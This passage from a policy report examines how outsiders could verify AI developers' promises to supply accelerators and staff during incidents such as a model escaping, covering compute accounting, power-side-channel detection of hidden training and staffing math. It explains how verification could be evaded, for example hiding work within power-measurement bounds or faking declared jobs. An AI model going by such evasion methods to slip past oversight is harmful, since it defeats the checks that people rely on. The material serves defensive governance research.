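An idle accelerator is available only if responders can use it with the right model and data in a secure enough environment. The developer may keep the model's weights in only a few restricted clusters. Copying them elsewhere takes time, and the developer may refuse because each copy gives thieves another target. If the model has escaped from one environment, running it again in a cluster with weak isolation could cause a second incident. The OpenAI safety jobs that were waiting for secure environments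 in August 2026 may have had accelerators allocated to them but none available.

The links between chips also affect whether a developer can use them to respond to an incident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. These groups could produce text efficiently but could not take part in a large distributed training run. A developer that accepted this restriction to prove that it wasn't secretly training couldn't use those chips to retrain a large model after an incident.

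An accelerator can also be in use without doing useful work. A job can hold 1,000 accelerators while most of them wait for data or repeat a calculation that nobody needs. To check a call-up promise, the verifier should count an accelerator only when a relevant job is making progress on it.

### Records that developers and cloud companies already keep

A scheduler log would probably be the most informative record. It typically shows who submitted a job, how many accelerators it received, when it started and stopped, and whether another job interrupted it. A verifier could calculate the baseline from the week before an incident and then see which accelerators changed jobs afterwards. But the developer runs the scheduler and writes the labels, so a job labeled "incident review" may not have reviewed an incident, and an incomplete export could leave out whole clusters.

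Cloud invoices come from another company, so a developer would find them harder to alter than its own records. They can confirm how many chips the developer rented, of what type and for how long. They usually don't show what the chips were used for, and they don't cover chips the developer owns. A bill for reserved capacity may be the same whether the chips ran all month or sat idle, in which case it is evidence of allocation but not use.

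The scheduler log and the invoice are more useful together. If the log shows 20,000 rented accelerators at work but the invoice covers only 12,000, the developer has to explain the difference. Power readings for the same building could show that the chips were mostly idle when the log recorded heavy use. None of these comparisons would show whether the work was for safety.

### From chip snapshots to compute accounting

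Researchers have mostly studied how to detect forbidden training, which is a different problem. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early, detailed detection system. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors would check that repeating parts of the run produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

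Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If one chip in ten had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such chip. Sampling could also help verify a call-up. If a tenth of the fleet had moved to incident work, a random sample of 1,000 chips should contain about 100 that had done so, give or take 20. Sampling works only if each chip keeps a log that the developer can't forge. Shavit's paper proposed a design with unsolved technical problems, and he noted that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

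Later proposals try to account for all of a data centre's capacity, an approach called *compute accounting*. The operator records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the records, and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which secure hardware issues receipts for jobs, and the operations listed on the receipts must add up to the data centre's total capacity.

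Compute accounting could help establish the baseline and the total, but it would have to be precise. A fleet of 200,000 accelerators provides 67.2 million accelerator-hours in 14 days, and the hypothetical promise requires 6.72 million of them. If the verifier can't account for 5% of the fleet's time, the missing hours equal half of what the promise requires.

Signed statements from chips, called attestations, could make the receipts harder to forge. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that some of the underlying features, such as a check that a chip has started with approved software, are already common. Proving which job a chip ran is still unsolved. They also consider power sensors and devices that intercept data passing between chips. They expect that developers could evade all these technical methods until researchers make substantial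 progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, so governments could use them sooner.

Their study covers thousands of chips used over several months. A call-up that ends after 14 days would leave a verifier much less time to notice and investigate a discrepancy.

### Inferring what a chip is doing

In 2026, researchers tested several ways to identify what kind of job a chip is running without reading the job's code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs and taught a classifier to distinguish training from other work. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. A cloud company could apply this method to its customers, because it controls the machines that report the readings. A developer that owns its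 machines could send false readings unless the hardware prevented tampering.

An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They found that training stands out most when the chip updates the model's weights, because this step draws less power than the rest. They also disguised training in four ways, such as mixing it with inference, and these disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

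Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the usual approach by training a detector only on declared work, so that it raised an alarm at anything else. Adding only 18 five-second windows of AI training to the 340 windows of declared work that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training, and it still raised no alarms on honest work. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording of declared work and test the detector with known examples.

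A power meter for a whole building needs far less access. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a method to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. In small training experiments, the strongest way they tested of disguising training required 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well.

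| Method | What it detects | Result | What it was tested on | Use outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Training | 98.2% accuracy overall; 43–87% on the hardest disguised jobs | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | The readings exist, but tamper-proof versions do not |
| Probe on power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy; caught 48–88% of the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip, 17 AI models | None reported |
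| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | Anything undeclared | Flagged at least 99.9% of windows with hidden training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | One chip, one small AI model | None reported |
| Building's power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | The rhythm of a large training run | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data | None reported |

These results are promising for detecting training, but verifying a call-up promise requires proof of a job's purpose, which none of the methods provides. Shavit pointed out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Similarly, a safety team retraining a model could produce much the same power trace as a product team improving it.

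Kimpson's method comes closest, because it tests whether a chip is doing what the developer declared. It would still work poorly in an emergency, when responders may need to run jobs that nobody has recorded before. When he left one ordinary type of declared work, processing prompts, out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of that work. It might also flag a new kind of incident investigation, just as it would flag hidden training. The developer could reduce this problem by recording likely incident jobs in advance.

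### How much a power reading can reveal

Power readings are weaker still at showing how much work a chip has done. Kimpson and colleagues express the total energy as

**E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀.**

Here C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind uses per operation, and E₀ is overhead such as the power an idle chip draws. The verifier sees only E. A developer can run the declared work with less energy than the verifier assumes and use the savings for hidden work.

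Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. For declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in faster 8-bit ones, the A100 measurements give two limits on the hidden work, each as a multiple of that capacity:

- The energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26, because more declared work leaves more uncertainty about its energy use.
- The time limit is 2(1 − h), because the hidden work must fit into the remaining time and runs twice as fast.

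The smaller limit applies. The developer can hide the most when the two are equal, at h = 0.42, where both are about 1.16. A verifier using the meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the verifier can repeat the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, and other restrictions also hold, the bound falls to 5.9%. In a fleet of 200,000 similar chips, that would still be the capacity of 11,800 accelerators, more than half of the invented promise.

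The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran. That is reasonable when the concern is hidden training, but a developer that has made a call-up promise might claim safety work it didn't do. It could draw the expected power by running pointless arithmetic. Kimpson's detector treated training the same whether updates were kept or all thrown away, so the electrical signal didn't show whether a model had learned anything. To check that the work was real, a verifier would have to repeat a sample of it or examine its results, such as the transcripts a model had reviewed.

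### What usage records show about a call-up promise

Good records can show how much compute went to safety last month and which chips the developer has today, but not whether managers would stop a valuable training run or take accelerators from paying customers. A scheduler that interrupts thousands of small jobs every day may never have interrupted the company's largest one, and only a live preemption trial would show whether it can.

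The records can, however, show how much the developer would have to give up. A developer with 30,000 accelerators running interruptible work in suitable clusters could send 20,000 of them to an incident with little sacrifice. If every accelerator were either serving customers or part of a single training run, managers would have to accept a large loss to keep the same promise. A verifier could use the scheduler log to track each week how many accelerators in suitable clusters are running interruptible work, and would have reason to worry if the number fell below 20,000.

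## Measuring staff and other resources in kind

The hypothetical promise also includes 60 qualified staff. A company can easily count its staff, but the count gives little idea of how many could help in an incident. A useful responder knows the system that failed, has permission to access it and is rested. Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop a training run without first finding a senior manager.

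### How long a newcomer takes to become useful

Google relies on specialised engineers to keep its services running. Most of their teams expect new hires to take three to nine months to be ready for on-call duty, according to Google's *On-Call*. One new team of seven took over three services in three months, but it had two experienced members, practised handling past failures and could ask the outgoing team for help.

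Even software developers who move within the same company can take more than six months to settle into a new team, according to earlier research cited in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021). Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues found in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* that poor documentation and waiting for access and permissions made new hires at Microsoft less productive. An AI developer could fix both problems before an incident.

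AI tools may help new staff become productive sooner. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reports that new engineers who used AI daily completed their tenth code submission in 49 days, compared with 91 days for those who didn't use it. DX, a software vendor, compared engineers at six companies but didn't randomly assign who used the tools, so the daily users may have been quicker learners anyway. Even 49 days is far too long to meet a 24-hour deadline.

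These figures are for ordinary work. With clear instructions, a reassigned engineer could probably review transcripts on the first day, but probably couldn't repair an unfamiliar cluster that soon.

### Brooks's law in an emergency

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) gives his three reasons. New people need training, which takes colleagues away from their own work. A larger team spends more time communicating. And some tasks can't easily be divided, so extra people don't finish them sooner.

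An incident with a 24-hour deadline resembles a project that is already late. Suppose a newcomer takes up c hours of an experienced responder's time, becomes useful after r days and then does h hours of useful work a day. In a response lasting D days, the newcomer contributes more than the training costs if

**h(D − r) > c.**

If training a newcomer takes 16 hours of a colleague's time and the newcomer does six useful hours of work a day from the end of the third day, the response has to last more than 5.7 days for the newcomer's work to exceed the time spent on training. The newcomer would be a net help over a 14-day response but would slow the team down on the first day.

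McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, argued that late projects usually have much longer to run than their managers think, so added staff have time to become productive. He also thought Brooks had exaggerated the burden of training new staff. His argument about time may apply to incidents too. Anthropic's transcript search grew more than three-thousandfold after it began. A company that waits until it knows the size of the job may call for help too late. It might do better to call extra people on the first day and accept that they will initially slow the experts down.

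The data support a weaker version of Brooks's claim. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects and found that, after accounting for how developers collaborated, doubling a team's size was associated with 22–30% lower average productivity per member. A team twice the size would therefore still produce 40–56% more in total. The study compared teams of different sizes and did not test adding people to late projects. It also found lower productivity in teams whose members more often edited other people's code, and reassigned responders would be doing that almost all the time.

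Even the direction of team size's effect on productivity depends on how researchers measure it. One study of open-source projects found that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects, while another found that it grew more slowly in all 58 it examined. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) replicated both studies and found that differences in method explained more of the disagreement than differences in the projects. For example, one study counted edited files and measured team size over 5 days, while the other counted changes to the text and measured team size over 295 days.

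Extra staff may also hurt the quality of the work more than they delay it. QSM, a software-estimation company, reports in *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* that its large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, but that the effects on quality and cost were larger. In an incident, a hurried newcomer could delete the logs that investigators need.

How much extra people help probably depends on the task. Fifty people can divide up a set of transcripts to read, provided they apply the same standard, more easily than they can divide up the search for a single fault in a scheduler.

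### Sixty names, eight people on duty

The 60 staff in the hypothetical promise could keep 20 people on duty only if nobody took a day off. A more realistic roster would first exclude people who can't respond. Suppose that six are on leave or ill, eight others are also on a second roster needed for the same incident, and another twelve don't have access to the systems they would need.

| Stage | People |
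|---|---|
| Named in the promise | 60 |
| After removing six on leave or ill | 54 |
| After removing eight on a second roster | 46 |
| After removing twelve without system access | 34 |
| **On duty at any moment for 14 days** | **8** |

Filling one position around the clock for 14 days takes 336 hours. Someone who works five eight-hour shifts a week provides 80 hours in that time, so each position needs 4.2 people, and the remaining 34 people can fill eight positions. To keep 20 people on duty, the company would need 84 available staff, so it would have to list about 148 people if the same proportion dropped out.

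The company could ask for longer hours. If the 34 worked 12 hours every day, 17 would be on duty at once, but each would work 84 hours a week. Google's *Being On-Call* warns that stress can push engineers towards hasty, habitual decisions and that night shifts harm their health. Google limits its engineers to two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes six hours of work on average, including the follow-up. It also wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, since people who rarely respond may discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. If someone on a roster has not been called for a year, their listing is therefore weaker evidence that they could handle an incident.

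Eight people on duty may still include nobody with an essential skill. If only four of the 34 staff know how to preempt the largest training jobs, those four can work 320 hours in total, 16 fewer than needed to keep one of them on duty throughout. A verifier should therefore repeat the calculation for each role.

The twelve people without access are the easiest to make available, because an administrator might grant them permissions within minutes. But good security makes this group larger. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut permanent access rights in 2026, which protects their models from theft but leaves fewer people who can open a system at night. A developer could prepare emergency permissions that take effect when a named officer declares an incident and expire afterwards. An outsider could then ask when the company last activated these permissions and how long that took.

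### How other fields measure readiness

American nuclear plants count people by function. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets a minimum number of staff on each shift for each emergency function and requires plants to bring in more soon after declaring an emergency. In 2011 it gave operators until December 2012 to submit a detailed analysis showing that nobody on shift had other duties that would keep them from doing their emergency job in time. NRC guidance lets operators assign many of these functions to workers who also have other duties, but the operator has to show that no credible accident would draw those workers away from their emergency function. The eight people on two rosters in the example would probably fail that test.

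NEI (2011), the nuclear industry's guidance for this analysis, tests the roster against specific accidents, such as a major loss of coolant or a fire that forces staff out of the control room. An AI developer could do the same for a model that escapes at night during the company's largest training run. Within the first few minutes, staff would have to stop the model's jobs, preserve the logs and warn the victims. A roster that assigned all three tasks to one engineer would fail the test, even if it listed enough people.

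Military readiness ratings show what can go wrong when organisations rate themselves. *Military Readiness*, by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that formal reports had sometimes rated forces as readier than personnel in the field suggested. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1998) judged the Defense Department's quarterly reports too vague for Congress to use in overseeing the forces. In 2003, GAO reported that the measures behind some ratings varied by 10 percentage points or more, and that the department often didn't give outsiders the precise figures. On a roster of 60, a rating that covers 80% to 90% could mean anywhere from 48 to 54 people.

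The Army and Marine Corps later required units to submit objective data on personnel and equipment alongside their commanders' assessments, which GAO considered a general improvement. AI developers' survey answers about duty rosters and drills are still self-ratings with no published data to support them.

Having enough people and equipment doesn't guarantee that a military force can do its job. Inside Defense reports that the resource ratings of American air and space forces rose in the five years to 2021, while their mission capability ratings fell. A developer could likewise fill every place on its roster while its ability to investigate an escaped model declined.

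Hospitals have the same problem with double counting. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* describes simulated emergencies in which American health officials realised that their plans probably counted some nurses and security officers twice, because these staff worked at several institutions. One participant had spare tents and beds but complained, "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them." Most of the plans for extra capacity lacked the detail staff would need to carry them out quickly.

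The scarcest role can limit how much work a whole organisation can take on. *An assessment of existing surge capacity of tertiary healthcare system* calculated that the major public hospitals in one Pakistani province had enough doctors for 27.5% more patients but too few nurses for any increase. Managers can compensate by keeping spare staff, and the managers interviewed for *Mapping infectious disease hospital surge threats to lessons learnt in Singapore* considered a 30% reserve of nurses ideal.

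Too many responders can also cause trouble. *Registered nurses’ experience as disaster preparedness coordinators during a major incident* describes an emergency in which hospitals had nearly twice the staff they needed. Some coordinators found the surplus reassuring, but it crowded the command centre and hindered management until the extra staff were sent away with a time to return. An AI developer that called in all its responders at once would easily meet a 24-hour target but might have nobody rested for the second night. A verifier should therefore count the staff on duty on the tenth day as well as the first.

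### Where the responders come from

A developer can staff its response to an incident with people who already work on safety. Suppose it has 100 long-term safety researchers who each work 40 hours a week. It assigns 60 people to the response, 35 from this group and 25 from product teams.

| Work | Hours a week before | Hours a week during the response |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | 0 | 2,400 |
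| Long-term safety research | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| **All safety work** | **4,000** | **5,000** |

The company could truthfully announce that 60 people were working on the incident, but total safety work would have risen by only 1,000 hours a week, or 42% of the hours spent on the response. The other 58% would have come from research that might have prevented a later incident.

Using safety researchers may still be the right decision, since they often know the models best. A promise could allow this but require the company to report how many hours each kind of safety work lost. It could also set a minimum number of responders from outside the safety teams. Anthropic's 150 product engineers in April 2026 would have counted towards this minimum, but the researchers it moved might not have, depending on what they had been studying.

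To measure additionality, an outsider would need records of each person's assignments for about three months before the incident and three months after. A single week is a poor baseline for staff because holidays and deadlines distort it. The records should also show how many hours each person spent on the response, who took over their old work and when they returned to it. Names aren't necessary if each person has a consistent code.

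Overtime complicates the count. *Hospital Staffing during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* separates added staff, added hours and lost hours. If safety researchers respond to an incident at weekends and keep up their usual work, the company gains hours without adding staff. If they then take two weeks off to recover, it loses many of those hours. The hospitals' specialists also had to train or supervise the added staff, so a developer should record the time its own experts spend doing so.

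Code submissions could help confirm the time records, but they miss the work of people who spend the day reading transcripts or talking to victims. The result can also depend on which tool extracts the data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three studies of software projects with four tools. The figures often differed between tools, in one study by enough to change the overall conclusion. The developer and verifier should therefore agree on the tool and the measure before an incident, when neither knows which choice would favour it.

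### Models, advice, data and secure facilities

A developer may promise other resources in kind, which are also easy to count in ways that reveal little. The last column lists suggested measures, based on the work that incidents have required.

| Resource | Easy to count | More useful to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Accounts for outside investigators | Time until an investigator can run the exact version involved |
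| Expert advice | Specialists under contract | Time until a suitable specialist starts work |
| Data | Transcripts kept | Share of deliberately planted records that a search finds |
| Secure facilities | Restricted clusters | Incident jobs that can start there at once |

Specialists are the staff most likely to be double-counted, as the nurses who worked at several hospitals were. If three developers had the same biosecurity expert under contract and their models caused related incidents in the same week, at least two of the developers might have to wait. Only someone who could see all three contracts would notice the problem beforehand.

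Planted records would test whether a search covers everything it should, and might have exposed the batch that Anthropic's first search missed.

### Should AI agents count as staff?

AI agents can do work that used to require people, such as reading transcripts, so a developer might want to count 1,000 agents towards its promised staff. But agents run on accelerators, so if the developer has already promised those accelerators, it would be counting the same resource twice.

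Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents still need considerable supervision in incident work. When Claude reviewed transcripts for Anthropic, people had to judge the worst cases. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack rated their agents' judgement well below a human researcher's.

People can therefore become the bottleneck. If 1,000 agents each produce five findings a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes 833 hours a day. The eight people on duty in the roster example provide 192 hours a day, enough for 1,152 of the 5,000 findings. They could check only a sample, but would have to accept some errors. A thousand copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

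Agents may also be unavailable when the company most needs them. If a response plan had relied on OpenAI's most advanced models to run code in its research clusters, it would have lost much of its workforce when OpenAI paused such runs after the Hugging Face attack. The developer should therefore name a second model for incident work, preferably from a different family, and rehearse with it.

It seems best to count agents as compute and their supervisors as staff, and to report separately how much checked work the two produce together. This rule may need revision as models improve. If a person had to check only one in 100 of the agents' findings, the eight people on duty could supervise about 23,000 agents at the same rate of work, and headcount would matter much less.

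### Money or function

Valuing all these resources in money would let an outsider add them up, compare companies and calculate a penalty for a shortfall. At an assumed $200 an hour, 80 hours of work from each of 60 staff would be worth $960,000. The accelerators in the same promise are worth about $13.4 million, so staff time would make up less than 7% of the total.

That percentage badly understates their importance, because accelerators are of little use without staff to investigate. If a $200 million penalty were proportional to the value of what was missing, a developer that sent every accelerator and no staff would owe only about $13 million. Money values also don't reflect timing, since an engineer who arrives on the third day costs the same per hour as one who arrives on the first. And some resources have no market price, such as access to an unreleased model, which a developer could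 value at almost any amount.

Measuring by function avoids these problems. The developer could promise to search ten million transcripts within 24 hours, with a person checking every serious finding, and decide for itself how many people, agents and accelerators to use. But an outsider can't combine a transcript search and a cluster repair into one total, or easily compare two companies that promised different functions. A developer could also prepare thoroughly for the tasks it named and neglect the rest.

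Function is the better test of whether a developer kept a call-up promise. The contract could then set a separate penalty for each function that failed, so the developer couldn't make up for missing investigators by sending more chips.

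## What timed tests in other industries have shown

Four American industries already promise to provide people or equipment by a deadline. Nuclear plants call emergency staff in from home, oil companies bring containment equipment to a spill, power stations generate when the grid runs short, and airlines lend aircraft and crews to the military. Regulators test some of these promises, and real emergencies have tested others. The best data come from electricity, because meters recorded how much power stations generated during a severe storm in December 2022.

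### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant keeps enough people on shift to start handling an emergency and calls in the rest. Federal guidance from 1980 suggested that the extra staff arrive in two groups, after 30 and 60 minutes. The NRC, which regulates the plants, later proposed 60 and 90 minutes, citing better technology and decades of experience with emergency staffing. The NRC and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, now judge plans by the standards in their *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019). A draft of that document, *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, offered its list of arrival times as a model for operators writing their own plans. Once a plan is in force, the operator has to follow it.

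The clock starts when the plant declares an emergency, and the invented promise of 20,000 accelerators and 60 staff also runs from declaration. A plant can't gain much time by declaring late, because federal rules require operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the warning signs reaching the control room. If the first group has 60 minutes to arrive, it should be in place within 75 minutes of those signs. An AI developer whose promise runs from declaration has no such deadline for declaring unless the promise includes one.

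Before its 2011 rule, the NRC had ordered operators to check whether responders had conflicting duties. It issued that order after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Federal Register (2011).

Each US nuclear plant holds a large exercise every two years, which federal evaluators watch. Everyone knows the date long in advance, and the operator sends the NRC the scenario at least 60 days before, although participants don't see it. Operators also run call-out drills, some of them at night or at weekends and without warning. In some, staff only answer the call and estimate when they could arrive. In others, they have to drive in. Drills that require staff to drive in are much better evidence of mobilisation time, because an estimate can't reveal a blocked road or an expired entry badge.

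The NRC publishes performance indicators for every plant each quarter. One is the percentage of important decisions, such as classifying the emergency and notifying the state, that staff made correctly and on time over the previous two years. A plant needs at least 90% to stay in the top band. Another is the percentage of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, an exercise or a real event over the same period, for which the top band starts at 80%. Plants that fall below these levels face extra inspections. If an operator does not correct serious deficiencies in its emergency preparations within four months, the NRC can order it to shut down the reactor.

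Nearly all plants are in the top band nearly all the time. The plants may well be good at this, but their operators schedule most of the drills and score the results themselves, subject to NRC inspection. Neither percentage measures how long staff took to arrive. A plant could score 98% for its decisions while half its night responders lived two hours away, and an inspector would have to learn that from the call-out records.

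It is hard to know how well the exercises predict performance in a severe accident. The rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no American plant has had one as serious since.

### Oil spills

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Congress then required tankers, and later other large vessels, to have approved response plans that name the contractors who would respond. GAO's *Improved Analysis of Vessel Response Plan Use Could Help Mitigate Marine Pollution* (2020) explains that regulations set the times by which equipment and personnel must arrive. The contracts for removing oil must also let the Coast Guard verify that the equipment is available through tests, inspections and exercises.

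The US Coast Guard tests spill response plans for vessels and for fixed sites such as fuel terminals. Its officers begin an exercise without warning and time the response to an imaginary spill. Its *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) gives terminals one hour to put boom, a floating barrier, around the spill and two hours to deploy skimmers, which collect oil from the surface. A company gets no credit for just bringing the equipment to the site. After its fuel depot at Charleston passed such a test, DLA, the US military's supply agency, said that staff had to stop everything else and reach particular milestones by set times.

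These exercises are good tests of the response to a small spill. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017) limits them to the "average most probable discharge", which federal regulations cap at 50 barrels, or 2,100 gallons. The Exxon Valdez spilled more than 5,000 times as much. Coast Guard units are also not allowed to run several exercises at once to test whether a contractor can handle them all. Many companies rely on the same contractors, so each company could pass its own exercise even if their shared contractor had too little equipment for two spills on the same day.

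The Coast Guard treats the deadlines as planning criteria, not performance standards, and lets its officers allow some extra time for the conditions on the day. That is reasonable in a storm, but if an officer accepts skimmers after two and a half hours and records only a pass, nobody reading the result can tell whether the company met the two-hour target.

Exercises are also rare. The quotas for fiscal year 2026 total about 140 nationwide, while there are roughly 3,000 vessel plans covering 27,000 vessels. Even if the Coast Guard used every exercise on vessels and never tested the same plan twice, it would need about 21 years to test them all. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY23* (2022), companies that pass also receive a temporary exemption. This spares good companies some disruption, but it also means that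 a company that has just passed knows it can relax for a while.

The Coast Guard's definitions of its maritime response measures include the percentage of distress calls in which a rescue unit arrives within two hours, but not a pass rate for these exercises. The response time runs from the first request for a unit until one reaches the scene, so it includes warming up the engines and planning the mission. A pass rate based on 140 exercises a year would be fairly informative. If 20% of companies failed, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. Readers would still need to interpret the rate carefully, because busy ports choose whom to test partly by risk.

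The Coast Guard may also have had a reason to pass companies. Under the rules for fiscal year 2018, the performance measure it reported to its parent department counted exercises "conducted and successfully completed", and units had to explain any shortfall against their quotas. An officer who failed a company might therefore have needed to run another exercise. The 2026 rules remove the quoted words and don't count a repeat exercise after a failure towards the year's quota.

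For larger emergencies, the Coast Guard relies much more on documents. GAO found that the Coast Guard had verified salvage and firefighting capability for only 71 of more than 3,000 vessel plans. Some subcontracts required vessels to respond only "as available". A senior Coast Guard lawyer considered such terms inconsistent with the regulations, but the Coast Guard didn't review subcontracts when approving plans. An AI developer could have the same problem if it counted rented accelerators that the cloud company was free to give to someone else.

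In September 2019 the car carrier Golden Ray capsized off Georgia with more than 300,000 gallons of oil on board. Within about five hours the ship was on fire and rescuers had reached 20 of the 24 people aboard, but a vessel capable of fighting the fire took 31 hours to arrive. The ship's response plan took effect soon after the accident. GAO could not establish whether the vessels and equipment named in the plan were the first to respond. The Coast Guard began recording in 2018 whether companies followed their plans in real incidents, but by 2020 it still wasn't fully analysing the results to improve its reviews.

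Penalties range from warnings to revoking a company's response plan. The Coast Guard took 149 enforcement actions over vessel response plans from 2014 to 2018, including 93 warnings that its Anchorage office issued in 2014, when the rules first applied to vessels other than tankers. The Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees many inland oil sites, can also take enforcement action after a surprise exercise. It ran 47 of these exercises in the year to August 2023, according to its *2023 Emergency Management Accomplishments Report* (2023). Some states have stronger penalties. In Oil Spill Task Force's *2025 Drills High Level Summary Table* (2026), Alaska lists additional exercises, changes to the company's plan and, in extreme cases, suspending or revoking the plan. A company may be unable to operate without an approved plan, which would probably cost it far more than a fine.

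A testing programme can also weaken over time. Marine Link reports that an official review after a very large spill found that the Coast Guard's preparedness work had "atrophied", probably in part because of competing security duties and inexperienced staff. The Coast Guard revived its unannounced exercises in 2015. Staff turnover remained a worry, raised by 12 of the 18 outside organisations that GAO interviewed about exceptions to the standard rules. Whoever tests AI developers would need to keep staff who understand computing clusters, and the developers would be trying to hire the same people.

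### Electricity

A capacity market pays the owners of power stations to be ready to generate in a future year, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. Large electricity users can earn similar payments by promising to cut their consumption when supply runs short. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., was due to pay nearly $4 billion for the year that included Winter Storm Elliott, according to Utility Dive.

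Power station owners prove their stations' capacity in seasonal tests, and they largely choose the day. They can therefore show that a station reaches full output when its equipment is working, its fuel has arrived and its staff are prepared. These tests are useful for measuring how much a station can generate, but they are much weaker evidence that it will start on the coldest morning of the year.

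Winter Storm Elliott arrived just before Christmas 2022. At the start of 23 December, unplanned outages had already removed about 12,000 megawatts, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023). On the 24th the total reached 47,000 megawatts, almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity. The American Public Power Association reports that gas-fired stations accounted for 70% of the outages, and that equipment failures caused most of the gas outages. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) gives a wider count of about 57,000 megawatts for that morning's peak, which includes stations that started late and pumped-storage reservoirs that operators had not been able to refill. PJM therefore had little of this reserve left on the second day.

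Failures on this scale would be almost impossible if stations broke down independently. If a grid has 100 equal stations and each has an independent 6% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that 24 or more fail that day is less than one in ten million. But extreme cold freezes equipment at many stations at once and disrupts the gas supply they share. Testing each station separately on a mild day would never reveal this.

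PJM had raised its penalties in 2016, after 22% of its capacity failed on the worst day of the January 2014 cold outbreak known as the Polar Vortex. Elliott was the first wide test of the new penalties, and 24% of capacity failed. The two storms were different, and more stations might have failed in 2022 under the old rules, but higher penalties clearly hadn't solved the problem.

The penalties came to about $1.8 billion for roughly 750 power stations and other resources, or 83% of what those resources had earned in capacity payments for the year. Owners challenged the charges, and PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info* records that the federal energy regulator approved a settlement of all the complaints. The settlement cut the total by about a third, to roughly $1.2 billion. The penalized owners kept almost half of their payments, on average. A company deciding whether to prepare for an emergency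 might reasonably expect a similar reduction in any penalty.

Failures to deliver were easy to detect because every station has a meter. The condition for honouring a promise, which compares a company's costs with the likely penalty, applies to companies that could deliver but might prefer not to. Many of the owners in Elliott could not have delivered that morning however much they spent. A penalty can still help by persuading owners to protect their equipment months earlier, but only if they take the risk of a rare storm seriously.

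On the evening of 23 December, PJM also called on large electricity users that had promised to reduce demand within 30 minutes, and then on others that had 60, according to a PJM timeline (2023). Measuring their response was difficult. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) recommended checking whether the formula for measuring their performance reflected the real benefit to the grid. For example, a factory that had already closed for Christmas might get credit for using little power, although it had changed nothing when PJM called. The same problem would arise if an AI developer promised new safety compute and counted monitors that were already running.

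PJM still avoided cutting off its customers. It had contracted for more capacity than it expected to need, and it asked the public to use less. An AI developer that expected 24% of its reserve to fail would have to set aside about 26,300 accelerators to be reasonably sure of delivering 20,000.

### Airlines

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is the closest match to diverting accelerators from paying work. Since the 1950s, American airlines have promised commercial passenger and freight aircraft that the military can call up in an emergency. The fleet has three stages of increasing size. Once the military assigns a mission, an airline has 24 hours to make an aircraft ready in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. Airlines must have four crews for each aircraft and can't count pilots who would be called away as military reservists, which prevents the double counting that weakened the hospital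 plans.

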